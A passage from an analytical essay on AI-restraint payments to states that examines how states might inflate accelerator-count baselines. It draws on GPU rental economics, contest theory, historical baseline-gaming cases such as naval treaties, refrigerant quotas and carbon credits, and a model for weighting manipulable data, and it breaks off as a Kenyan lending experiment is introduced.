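The rental data partly support both sides. One-year H100 rents fell by about 21% a year from early 2023 to October 2025. The median rent for the oldest group of chips fell at a similar pace, from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026 (Sarı, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*). But H100 rents rose in 2026, four years after the chip's release. A Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), attributes a 22% rise in one month to buyers who couldn't get newer chips.

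These figures allow a rough estimate of R if we assume that a state rents out each H100e for 70% of the year, that the rent falls by 20% a year, and that electricity, staff and repairs cost $2,000 a year per H100e. The 70% and the $2,000 are guesses. After running costs, five years of rent have a present value of $34,200 if the rent starts at $2.35 an hour, and $22,300 if it starts at $1.70. The rows with three years of use show the results if Burry is right.

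| What the state does with an H100e | Cost | Recovered | Break-even payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents it out for five years, from $2.35 an hour | $32,300 | $34,200 | None needed |
| Rents it out for three years, from $2.35 an hour | $32,300 | $26,700 | $1,300 |
| Rents it out for five years, from $1.70 an hour | $32,300 | $22,300 | $2,300 |
| Rents it out for three years, from $1.70 an hour | $32,300 | $17,800 | $3,350 |
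| Installs it and leaves it idle | $32,300 | $0 | $7,450 |
| Leaves it in its box (B200) | $14,600 | $0 | $3,350 |

The rise in rents between October 2025 and March 2026 was enough to lower the break-even payment from $2,300 a year to zero. If a payer fixed a five-year rate just below the break-even point at signing, buying chips for the payment could become profitable within months. Counting only installed chips protects the payer better, because it more than doubles what an idle chip costs the state.

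### When ordinary AI services stay legal

An agreement that bans frontier training but allows ordinary AI services, like the draft by Scher and colleagues, lets the state earn these rents. The state then collects both rent and a restraint payment on the same chips, so buying real chips to inflate the payment costs it little or nothing. If the agreement required states to switch off their new chips, inflating the payment this way would cost $7,450 a year per H100e. But the state would then be giving up hospital and banking software as well as frontier training, and would want more money for it.

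The agreement could push rents down. SemiAnalysis reports that AI laboratories dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, so a halt to frontier training might free up many chips. However, SemiAnalysis attributes the 2026 shortage mainly to AI agents and to image and video generation, which would stay legal. Blockworks cites an estimate that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. That leaves $4 billion for electricity, staff and interest, so the average owner was doing less well than the top row of the table suggests.

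Whether buying chips would pay also depends on the attribution rule. Under a location or ownership rule, a state with few AI companies of its own could rent its chips to foreigners and still count them for the payment, but under a use rule it would have to choose between the two.

A state could also recover the money by reselling the chips. Suppose it buys an H100e for $20,000, leaves it idle for the count and sells it a year later for 20% less. The net cost in present value is about $4,760. If the baseline stays fixed for the rest of the term, the state breaks even with a payment of only $1,100 a year.

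A 20% loss may be too pessimistic for 2026. Barkr's index of second-hand GPU prices was at 118 in March, meaning a given model sold for 18% more than in July 2024. But Kroll's *Valuing AI Servers* describes the second-hand market as limited, with resale restrictions on the newest hardware, so a state might not find buyers for 50,000 chips at the listed price. *AI Chip Lifespans*, by Princeton CITP, warns that an old chip is worth almost nothing once its power and cooling cost more than its computing sells for. Until then the price can hold up well, and a state that bought chips only for the count would sell them long before that point.

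### A shared pool becomes a contest

With a fixed rate, each state can decide what to buy without considering the others. A fixed pool creates what economists call a share contest, in which a state's purchases also reduce its rivals' shares and so give them a reason to buy more.

Suppose n equal states start with no chips and divide a pool Z in proportion to compute. All pay the same net price per H100e, so state i's share of the compute equals its share of the total net spending. If it spends x<sub>i</sub> and all states together spend X, it gains:

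Z × x<sub>i</sub> / X − x<sub>i</sub>

It keeps buying until another dollar of chips brings in exactly one dollar from the pool, which happens when:

Z × (X − x<sub>i</sub>) / X<sup>2</sup> = 1

Equal states spend equal amounts, so X is n times x<sub>i</sub>. Each state then spends Z(n − 1)/n<sup>2</sup>, and together they spend:

X = Z × (n − 1) / n

Two states together spend an amount equal to half the pool on chips, and ten states spend nine tenths. If the pool is $10 billion, each of the ten spends $900 million and receives $1 billion, the same as if nobody had bought chips. The payer has spent $10 billion to make the signatories $1 billion better off in total.

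Cheaper chips don't reduce the waste, because the states buy more of them. At a net cost of $8,000 per H100e, the ten states spend $9 billion on 1.1 million H100e. At $4,000, they spend the same amount on twice as many. These are net costs, and the states would need more money up front. In the $8,000 case, with a purchase price of $20,000, they would have to spend $22.5 billion first and recover the rest later. If rents covered the whole price, the chips would have no net cost, and the states would buy until the supply ran out.

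The nine-tenths result is standard in the literature. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, derive it as a special case and ask when spending would differ. In their model, contestants spend less when an extra dollar is worth less to them, so a state might spend less competing for a sum that was already large for its budget. They also cite laboratory experiments in which people in share contests put in about 30% more effort than the theory predicts. If ten governments did the same, they would spend $11.7 billion competing for a $10 billion pool. Finance ministries are probably more careful than volunteers playing for small stakes, and real lobbying tends to cost far less than the prize, which economists call the Tullock paradox.

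Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives a version that covers the square-root formula. If a state's share depends on its compute raised to a power of at most one, total spending is multiplied by that power. Under √(C × T) the power is one half, so ten states with equal and fixed numbers of researchers would waste 45% of the pool on chips instead of 90%. But if they could also pay to hire or relabel researchers, they would waste another 45% on that.

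### Unequal starting stocks

States that already own chips have less reason to buy more, because a new chip dilutes the value of the ones they have. In a pool, one more H100e is worth:

(Z / total compute) × (1 − the state's own share)

In the $10 billion pool shared by States A, B and C, this is $1,700 for State A, $16,500 for State B and $18,000 for State C. At a net cost of $8,000, States B and C would therefore buy chips and State A would not. If each bought until another H100e no longer paid for itself, they would reach these levels:

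| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e before | 500,000 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| H100e after | 500,000 | 226,000 | 226,000 |
| Share before | 90.6% | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| Share after | 52.5% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Change in payment | −$3.8 billion | +$1.5 billion | +$2.3 billion |
| Net cost of new chips | $0 | $1.4 billion | $1.8 billion |

Total waste is $3.2 billion, or 32% of the pool, compared with 67% for three equal states that start with nothing. Existing stocks therefore reduce the waste, but the state with the least to give up does most of the buying. State A loses $3.8 billion without doing anything wrong, so it might refuse to sign a pool agreement. State B gains only about $60 million after costs. If State C had bought nothing, State B would have bought more chips and gained about $840 million.

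In contest theory, a stock like State A's is a head start. *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (Franke, Leininger and Wasser, 2017) studies how an organiser could use head starts to make contestants spend more. A payer would want them to spend less, and could achieve this by giving existing chips more weight than new ones.

Unequal costs can also keep a state out of the contest. In Corchón's model, a state in a three-way contest buys no chips if they cost it at least twice as much as they cost its two equal rivals. Suppose States B and C could rent out their chips, bringing their net cost to $8,000 per chip. A third state that started without chips and had to leave new ones idle, at a net cost of $20,000 each, would buy none.

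### What holds buying back

State C is unlikely to get close to 226,000 H100e. At the Colossus 2 ratio, its 224,000 new H100e would need about 190 MW of IT power, and it now uses less than 2 MW. The chips would cost $4.5 billion at $20,000 each. Building the data halls, if it had to, would cost another $2.3 billion at $12 million per megawatt. The payments would arrive over five years, so a finance ministry would have to lend the money relying on a foreign promise of payment. The Emirati campus had far more money, and its first 200 MW still took nineteen months.

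Chips are also hard to get. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, says that demand still exceeds supply and that one company in Taiwan makes almost all of them. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks three inputs that can limit production: TSMC's most advanced silicon wafers, TSMC's chip packaging, and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside the processor).

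Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted by Longport in March 2026, said the tightest limit on compute supply had moved from packaging to power and then to data centres, and was returning to chip manufacturing. Prices of some memory were rising about four- or fivefold within a year, according to SemiAnalysis, and server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost. Some buyers delayed or dropped their projects. By spring 2026, customers had booked all the rental capacity due to open before August or September.

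World production could still supply two small states. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. States B and C together would want a fifth of that. In a shortage, though, they could get chips only by outbidding companies that had a use for them. The payment would then raise chip prices and shift chips from those companies to the two states, while adding little to the world's total.

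Different states control different parts of buying and running chips. The buyer controls its own budget and, largely, its own power grid. Taiwan hosts the wafer and packaging plants. The United States licenses the export of most advanced chips, including those TSMC makes for American designers.

If the United States were also making the payment, it could refuse export licences for the chip purchases that the payment encouraged. Epoch AI notes that exporters who want to send H200s to China already have to show that American customers won't lose supply. Companies may also hold back shipments before the government refuses a licence. In November 2026, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

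Washington might not use this power consistently. Nvidia would receive about $37,000 for each B200, while American taxpayers would cover the roughly $5,000 it added to the payment at the $2,000 rate. Nvidia would have little reason to press for the licence during a shortage, when it could sell the same chip to someone else, but it would have more reason if demand weakened. A state that lost a licence could also complain that the payer was keeping its baseline low to save money.

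Licences would do least to stop China, because it can buy from Huawei. The Ascend 910C costs about 80% more per H100e than the B200, but that price overstates the cost to China as a whole, because much of the money stays with Chinese companies. A coalition of European or Asian payers would have even less control, since it couldn't refuse American licences.

### Would states buy the chips anyway?

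The opposing view is that governments already want as many accelerators as they can get, for economic growth, military uses and independence from foreign suppliers. A state has reason to buy chips without any payment if renting them out covers their full cost, and a payment can't make the state buy more if the supply is sold out. On this view, the payment would affect the timing of states' purchases more than the total.

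Buying a planned chip early costs less than buying an extra one to leave idle. If a state already plans to spend $20,000 on an H100e next year, buying it this year costs $1,000 in interest, plus any price fall it misses, minus what the chip earns in the meantime. The $2,000 rate, which has a present value of $1,730, is far too low to cover the cost of an idle chip but could easily make it worth bringing a planned purchase forward. States are therefore likely to rush to buy chips just before the cut-off date, even at modest rates.

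Buying chips early is less harmful than buying extra ones. If a state would have owned the chips in the second year of the term anyway, they are part of the option it is giving up. A baseline taken before they arrive would leave them out, as a 2024 count would have left out most of the planned British capacity. When a state buys extra chips, the payer is charged for an option the state would otherwise never have had.

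If states had only bought chips early, their purchases after the cut-off date would fall below the previous trend by roughly the amount of the earlier rise, while extra purchases would leave the total permanently higher. To tell the two apart, a payer would need several years of data and a comparison with similar states that had not signed, because a new chip model or a change in export rules could produce the same pattern.

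Idle hardware would be a faster signal that a state had bought chips for the payment. A state that bought chips to use them would run them about as much as other owners do, unless it was still waiting for power. The choice of model is also a signal. EconoTimes put the H200's rent at $6.88 an hour in late November 2026 and the H100's at $2.95, although each counts as one H100e. A buyer who plans to use the chips has good reason to pay more for the H200, because its larger memory makes it better at running big models, while a buyer interested only in the count would choose the chip with the highest rated speed per dollar.

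Manufacturers' order books would be the best evidence of whether a state made a particular purchase to get the payment. If it ordered the chips before anyone had proposed a payment, the order can't have been a response to the proposal.

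## What happened when past payments and quotas used measured baselines

Nobody has yet paid a state for AI restraint, so there is no direct evidence of how states would respond. But governments have tied limits, payments and aid to measured quantities in other fields. Some of the people affected acquired more of what was being counted, while others lied about how much they had or disputed the definition.

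### Battleships in Washington

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington with a detailed plan to end an arms race. The naval powers would stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap many of those they had, and accept limits in proportion to their existing strength. Hughes proposed ceilings of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 tons for Japan.

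The delegates had to define existing strength, because the United States had 15 capital ships under construction. The Americans wanted to credit each unfinished ship according to how much of it was complete. Others objected that a ship isn't a warship until it can fight. The Americans replied that in an emergency, a ship 90% complete needs only the last 10% of the work. Japan, which stood to gain if only finished ships counted, asked for 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%.

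The dispute was sharpest over the Japanese battleship Mutsu, which Hughes had listed among the unfinished ships to scrap. Japan insisted that the ship was finished. Its navy had commissioned the Mutsu on 24 October, nineteen days before the conference opened, and it had a crew on board. Schoolchildren had reportedly donated money towards the ship, which made it harder for the government to give up.

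Japan kept the Mutsu and scrapped the older Settsu instead. In return, the United States completed two unfinished battleships, the Colorado and the West Virginia, and scrapped two older ones. Britain was allowed to build two new battleships, the Nelson and the Rodney. The ceilings rose to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. The dispute over the Mutsu thus raised the combined limit by 65,000 tons but left the ratio unchanged. Japan accepted a ceiling of 60% of the American or British one after the three powers agreed not to add fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

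No party had time to raise its baseline by building extra ships, since the Mutsu had taken more than three years to build. The invitations had gone out in the summer, but Hughes kept his plan secret until the opening day. It was also hard to claim a battleship that didn't exist, because foreign naval attachés followed the construction of each one. A navy could at most hurry to finish a ship that was nearly complete and then argue that it counted.

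A payer for AI restraint would have less protection, because a state with a data hall that already has power can install servers within weeks. The argument over which sites count as complete would be almost the same. If one state won full credit for a data centre whose chips had arrived nineteen days before the count, others would demand credit for their own unfinished sites. Under a fixed rate per H100e, the payer would then owe money for all of them.

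### Refrigerant quotas in China

Chinese refrigerant producers had more than three years' notice of which years would set their baseline. In October 2016 governments agreed the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that are also powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty text, reproduced in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), bases the limits for most developing countries on their average HFC production and consumption in 2020–2022, plus 65% of their baseline for HCFCs, an older group of refrigerants. From 2024 these countries must not exceed that total, and by 2045 they must get down to 20% of it.

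These limits apply to countries, but Chinese producers expected the government to divide the national limit according to each firm's output. China had set production quotas for HCFCs since 2013, and the resulting shortages had pushed up prices. CCR's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), an article in a Chinese chemical trade magazine, describes how some producers sped up construction of HFC plants to have them ready for the baseline years. In 2019, the industry added 170,000 tonnes of annual capacity for the three main HFCs.

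The firms then sold the gas at a loss. Securities Times (2023), a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that the refrigerant R32 was selling for 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne but cost about 18,000 to make. Juhua, one of the largest producers, sold 46% more HFCs in 2020 than in 2019 at prices 32% lower, and its profit fell from 899 million yuan to 95 million. The pandemic may explain part of that fall, but managers told the newspaper that they had sacrificed profit for quota. A manager at Yonghe, a smaller producer, said it had stopped making R32 a month or two before because its past output already entitled it to roughly enough quota. An employee of Sanmei, another producer, asked why anyone would sell at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer affected the quota.

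The calculation is similar to the break-even condition for chips. To raise its quota by one tonne a year, a firm had to make one extra tonne in each of the three baseline years. At the prices above, those three tonnes cost 54,000 yuan to make and sold for about 39,000, a loss of 15,000 yuan. The limit stays at its full level from 2024 to 2028. If the firm kept its quota for those five years, a profit of 3,000 yuan a tonne would repay the loss, before interest.

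As the firms had guessed, the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's draft plan for 2024, *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, set each producer's quota for each gas at its average verified output in 2020–2022. In the explanatory note, *《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, the ministry acknowledged that producers had kept supplies plentiful in those years to raise their quotas. It held back part of the national limit, partly to avoid adding to the oversupply.

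False reporting would have been difficult, because the ministry sent third-party inspectors to check the baseline output of every HFC producer in the country. But the inspectors were looking for gas that had been reported and never made, so they would not have caught gas that a producer really made just to raise its baseline. The same kind of inspection would also miss chips bought only to raise a restraint payment, because the chips would exist.

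It is unclear how much these firms raised the national limit. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, calculated in *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* that China's HFC consumption in 2023 was only 85% of its limit. It blames the baseline calculation for leaving too much room for growth. But the 65% added for older refrigerants would have left some room even if every firm had produced normally. That addition may also help explain why, according to EIA (2025), only 14 of the 122 developing countries with usable data consumed more than their baselines.

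China did act before the treaty required it to, freezing new production capacity for five common HFCs on 1 January 2022, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*. By then two of the three baseline years were over, and firms could still finish projects that already had environmental approval, according to IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs*.

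American producers had no such opportunity. The US Environmental Protection Agency based their 2024 allowances on each firm's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, according to EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*. Congress passed the underlying law only in December 2020, too late for any firm to raise its output in those years. India and several Gulf states, by contrast, have baseline years of 2024–2026, so their producers have had even longer to prepare than China's. Their figures will be a second test of the rule that China's producers exploited.

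Of the six cases, the refrigerant one is most like a count of accelerators. In both, inspectors can verify a valuable industrial product, and a high baseline brings in money for years. Buying extra chips is more tempting than making extra gas in one respect, because chips keep earning rent after the count, while the gas brought in nothing more once a firm had sold it. But refrigerant producers could expand at will, whereas a state that wants more accelerators has to find them in a sold-out market. By September 2022 the producers had capacity for 1.18 million tonnes a year of the three main gases, about twice what they had made in 2021.

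The Chinese case also shows that firms can inflate a baseline without the government planning it. The Chinese firms raised their output because they expected to receive the quotas. If a government promised to share its restraint payment with the companies that own the chips, those companies would have the same reason to buy more chips before the count.

### Waste gas and carbon credits

Under the Kyoto Protocol's carbon markets, some chemical plants could profit from making more waste, whereas the Chinese producers made something customers wanted.

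HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. According to figures in Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, a tonne of it warms the climate about 12,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another industrial gas, has an even stronger effect. A plant that destroyed a tonne of either gas could therefore earn thousands of carbon credits and sell them to polluters elsewhere.

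Destroying HFC-23 cost less than €1 per credit under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the scheme for projects in developing countries. Credits peaked at more than €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. At that price, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned about €288,000 and cost less than €12,000.

Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied Russian plants that earned credits under Joint Implementation, the corresponding scheme for industrialised countries. The more waste gas a plant destroyed, the more credits it earned. The project documents initially included safeguards against producing extra waste gas. In 2011 three large projects removed these safeguards and then raised their gas production to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's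 *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* names two of the companies as KCKK Polymer and HaloPolymer.

Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that waste at the Russian plants increased without a matching increase in their main product. The two normally rise together, so this is hard to explain except as a response to the credits. Still, Kollmuss said the researchers could not prove fraud, and Michael Yulkin, a Russian carbon-market expert, rejected the finding, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*. Schneider's earlier study, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found a similar pattern in the CDM, where plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for destroying it.

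According to Carbon Pulse, a study by Resources for the Future, an American research institute, found that some plants also inflated their CDM baselines by raising refrigerant output in 2001–2004, the years used to set them. These plants later received too many credits while others received too few, and these errors may have cancelled out. Such errors would still be a problem for restraint payments. A payer might spend the right total but overpay one state by a billion dollars, and an underpaid state would have good reason to leave the agreement.

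The wider record of Joint Implementation was also poor. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, conclude that about three-quarters of its credits probably didn't represent additional cuts. Of the six largest project types they examined closely, only the removal of nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants did well overall. Most credits therefore seem to have been earned for cuts that would have happened anyway, just as a state could collect money for giving up an AI programme it never intended to start.

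Accelerators are too expensive for a state to produce as waste, so metered electricity, which a state can waste cheaply, is the better comparison. Old chips carry a similar risk, because even a small payment per chip could persuade owners to keep them plugged in for the count instead of scrapping them. The Russian case also supports treating idle hardware as a warning sign, since the researchers relied on a similar mismatch between the waste and the main product.

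### Fishing boats and expected buybacks

Governments sometimes buy and retire fishing boats when a fleet has grown too large for its fish stocks. Critics often say that new boats gradually replace the old ones. In *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) extend this criticism by asking what happens when owners expect the buyback.

Suppose a boat costs $1 million and its owner can expect to recover only $900,000 from fishing and a later sale, so nobody would buy it. If owners think there is a 50% chance that the government will later pay them $300,000 above the market price, the expected return rises to $1.05 million and the boat becomes worth buying. More boats then join the fleet until competition for fish cancels the gain. The buyback may later remove some of them, but until then the expectation of it has helped make the fleet too large.

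A government could try to prevent this by promising never to buy boats. But owners have good reason to doubt the promise, because once there are too many boats, a buyback is often the easiest solution. Clark, Munro and colleagues' *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative* examines whether individual transferable quotas, which reduce the race for fish by giving each owner a tradable share of the catch, would help. It concludes that such quotas can't be relied on to remove the problem completely. *Buybacks in Fisheries*, from the tuna commission IATTC, also stresses that a buyback has lasting benefits only if the authorities can limit new investment afterwards.

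Clark and colleagues make a theoretical argument, so they do not count the boats that owners bought in the hope of a buyback. There is some evidence that owners anticipate public money in other ways. In Norway, boat owners dropped a plan to finance a buyback themselves after learning that the government was willing to pay. Eligibility rules can also encourage more fishing before a buyback, because if only the most active boats qualify, the owners of the others have a reason to fish harder.

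For AI, the closest parallel is a second agreement. States may expect to negotiate a new baseline when a five-year restraint payment expires, which would give them a reason to buy chips during the first term, even after its cut-off date. A state without an AI programme might also start one after seeing others collect payments. Judging by the fishing model, announcing that "this is the only count" would do little to discourage either, unless states believed that the payer could keep its word.

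### Televisions in Indonesia

Indonesian households had a much simpler way to influence what the government recorded. Most have no official record of their income, so the government decides who gets aid partly from a census of what people own. Households that own more are less likely to qualify.

Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested whether this changes what people buy. In 2015 they arranged for the government to add questions to the census, which covered 25 million households. Census workers asked about flat-screen televisions in half the provinces, chosen at random, and about the number of rooms in the other half. The two halves were otherwise comparable, so any later difference in televisions probably came from the question.

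In a separate national government survey about six months later, some 11% of households said they owned a flat-screen television. The share was 1.7 percentage points, or about 15%, lower in the provinces where the census had asked about televisions. By the following year the difference had disappeared.

Banerjee and colleagues then checked sales data from retailers that covered 85–90% of the market for large flat-screen televisions and found that sales had not fallen. Sales would have had to drop by 61% to explain the decline in televisions reported in the survey, and the data ruled out a drop of more than about 4%. At least 96% of the decline therefore came from how people answered the survey rather than from what they bought.

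Hiding a television is easy, and Indonesians tell stories of families who throw a tarp over theirs when a census worker arrives. Reported numbers of rooms and toilets did not change, perhaps because census workers could see them. Going without a television would have been a real sacrifice for an uncertain reward, since the government's formula was secret and used 34 household characteristics. The researchers estimated that hiding a television could have raised a household's chance of aid by up to 12 percentage points, but the household had no way to know that. The new questions the researchers asked were not in the formula.

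They suspect that people would change their behaviour more under a simple, public rule. Britain once taxed houses by the number of windows, and owners boarded windows up. A restraint payment would resemble the window tax more than the Indonesian census, because the states would negotiate the formula and know exactly what another H100e was worth. Indonesian families also wanted to appear to own less, while a state would want to appear to own more, and faking a chip for an inspector is harder than hiding a television. The steady television sales are therefore weak evidence that states wouldn't buy chips.

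The survey that recorded fewer televisions had no role in deciding who got aid, yet people in the experiment still gave it misleading answers. Once a restraint payment existed, a state's companies might similarly exaggerate their AI staff or data-centre power in ordinary national statistics. A payer couldn't treat those statistics as an independent check just because another ministry had collected them. The retailers' figures were more useful because shops had no stake in the aid programme. For accelerators, the best equivalent is the manufacturer's sales record.

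### Idle data centres in China

The last case involves AI chips directly, but it had no formal baseline. From 2023, Chinese authorities promoted AI computing as infrastructure, and local governments competed to host it. Officials could point to installed computing power as evidence of success, and developers could get land, loans and cheap electricity.

In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that developers had announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 new centres were running by the end of 2024. It cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the newly built computing capacity was idle. In July 2025 Reuters reported that only around 20–30% of such centres' capacity was in use, and described official plans for a national network to sell the surplus.

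These figures show that local governments and companies will build real AI capacity without enough customers for it, but not that they wanted it to stand idle. Some seem to have been more interested in the land and electricity than in computing. Others misjudged the market. They built centres in remote regions to train new models just as demand shifted towards running finished ones, which works better close to users.

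Demand has recovered since then, though it is unclear how much of the idle capacity has come into use. By 2026 Chinese companies were renting large amounts of computing power abroad, and the reported share of racks in use around Huawei's Horinger site was 76%. Good chips can be scarce while data halls sit idle if the idle chips are slow, badly connected or far from their users. Counting installed chips in early 2025 would have given every chip equal credit, and counting only chips in use would have missed those that customers used later.

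### Why the responses differed

| Case | Net cost of one more unit | Warning | Outside records | Reward | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Very high, with years of construction | Months | Foreign naval observers | A larger fleet | Dispute over what counted |
| Chinese HFCs | About 5,000 yuan a tonne | Over three years | Checks on every producer | A quota lasting years | Real inflation |
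| HFC-23 and SF6 | Very low | Throughout the scheme | Output of the main product | Credits worth many times the cost | Real inflation |
| Fishing boats | Price of the boat minus later income | Years, if owners expect it | Varies by country | The buyback price | Real inflation, in theory |
| Televisions | Almost nothing to hide one | Up to four years before the next census | Retail sales | A better but unknown chance of aid | False reporting |
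| Chinese data centres | High, but with land and power benefits | Years of encouragement | Partial data on use | Official favour and cheap inputs | Real building, much of it idle |

People inflated their baselines by actually acquiring more of what was measured when each extra unit cost less than the payment or quota it would earn and they had time to acquire it. For example, the refrigerant R32 was expensive to make, but producers recovered about 72% of the cost from customers.

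The same recovery rate roughly indicates how strongly states might respond. If a state recovered 72% of the price of a $20,000 H100e, its net cost would be about $5,600. The $2,000 rate, worth about $1,730 on the day of purchase, would cover less than a third of that. At the later rate of $31,250, the payment would be worth about $27,000, nearly five times the net cost. Refrigerant producers accepted three years of losses for a reward they could only estimate, so some states would probably buy chips well before the margin grew that large.

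Outside records seem to have affected how people inflated their figures more than whether they did. Chinese inspectors checked every producer, and the producers inflated their figures by making real gas. In Indonesia, nobody checked families' answers against possessions such as televisions, and families gave false answers. Better inspections could therefore lead a state to buy chips it would otherwise only have claimed to own. Cheating would be more expensive for the state, but the country whose AI development the payer wanted to restrain would also have more usable accelerators.

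Neither real inflation nor false reporting played much part at the Washington conference. The parties had little warning, but battleships were also slow to build and hard to hide, so it is unclear which of these protections mattered most. The two HFC systems make a better comparison because they cover the same gases. Chinese producers knew in advance which years would set their baseline, while the American baseline years had already passed when Congress acted. A state wouldn't need three years' warning to raise its accelerator count. If it already had servers on order, it could do so in the months between the first public proposal and the inspectors' arrival.

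## Designing a formula that is harder to inflate

A payer can't stop states from reacting to a formula, but it can choose one that allows for their reaction. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out how much a decision should depend on a measure that people can inflate. A payer that counts accelerators has the same problem as the search engines that rank websites and the colleges that read test scores in the paper's examples.

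### Why a proxy gets worse when more money depends on it

Put in terms of restraint payments, each state in their model has a true capacity and an ease of inflation. The payment rises by w for each unit of measured capacity, and states respond to that weight:

measured capacity = true capacity + w × ease of inflation

If w is zero, no state inflates the measure, so it is accurate, but the payer doesn't use it. As w rises, states inflate the measure more and it becomes less informative about their capacity.

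Inflated measurements mislead the payer because some states can inflate more easily than others. If every state could inflate equally easily, all the measurements would rise by the same amount and the payer could subtract it. But one state may have its own chip factory and cheap credit while another pays full price for imports, so the payer can't tell how much of a high chip count reflects capacity and how much reflects easy access to chips.

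Suppose capacity and ease are independent and each has a variance of 1. The payer also adds or subtracts a constant so that payments are right on average. The average squared error is then:

(1 − w)<sup>2</sup> + w<sup>4</sup>

The first part is the error from underpaying for real differences in capacity, and the second is the error from paying for inflation. A payer that relied on data from before any money was at stake would set w to 1, because measured and true capacity were the same then. Its error would be 1, no better than if it paid every state the same sum.

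If the payer could learn each state's true capacity after the first round, it would find that a weight of 0.5 fits the new data best. (The best-fitting weight is 1/(1 + w<sup>2</sup>), where w is the weight used in the round that produced the data.) States inflate less at 0.5, so the next estimate rises to 0.8. The following estimates are 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.68, where the best-fitting weight equals the one already in use. A payer who works out the states' reaction beforehand and chooses the weight that minimises the error gets about 0.59.

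| Rule | Weight w | Share of measured variation due to true capacity | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same payment for every state | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Ignore inflation | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate after each round | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Commit in advance | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |

The payer does better with a weight slightly below the 0.68 that the data support. Because 0.68 already makes the best use of the data, lowering it slightly loses almost no accuracy, while states immediately inflate less. Frankel and Kartik prove that the committed weight is below the re-estimated one for any correlation between capacity and ease, as long as the re-estimated weight is positive.

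The gain lasts only if the payer keeps to the weight it promised. With a weight of 0.59 the measurements become more reliable, and a regression on them would give a weight of 0.74. An official would then want to raise the weight, and states that expected this would inflate more from the start. A treaty can fix the weight, but that works only if there is one payer. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that made less use of credit data than the data justified would lose out to its competitors. Two rival coalitions trying to sign up the same states would be in the same position.

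The correlation between capacity and how easily states can inflate hardly changes the best weight but greatly changes the error. If the states with the most capacity also tend to inflate most easily (a correlation of 0.5), the best weight is 0.61 and the error falls to 0.15. If the weakest states inflate most easily (−0.5), the weight is 0.56 and the error rises to 0.43. Higher stakes change the weight more. It drops to 0.42 if states respond twice as strongly, perhaps because the payment per unit has doubled.

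Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The model assumes that inflation adds no real capability, but a state that buys accelerators does become more able to train a frontier model. It also assumes that the payer doesn't value ease of inflation. A payer may want to pay for that ease, because a state that can obtain 200,000 chips within a year has a valuable option even if it owns few today. Frankel and Kartik say their result can reverse if the decision-maker cares enough about ease of inflation. Their advice therefore suits false claims, idle chips and wasted power better than chips that a state could put to use.

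For the three invented states, a weight of 0.59 would lower the rate from $2,000 to $1,180 per H100e. To keep the total at $1,104 million, the payer would add a fixed $151 million to each state's payment. State A would receive $741 million, State B $210 million and State C $153 million, compared with $4 million for State C at the full rate. Every country with even a small number of chips would then want to sign. The payer could instead vary the fixed part with population or past GDP, which no state would change for the sake of the payment, but those are also poor guides to which states could build frontier AI.

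### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

The best test of such a rule comes from consumer lending. In Kenya, app-based lenders set loan limits based on how people use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built an app that imitates these lenders and recruited more than 1,500 people in Nairobi to install it.

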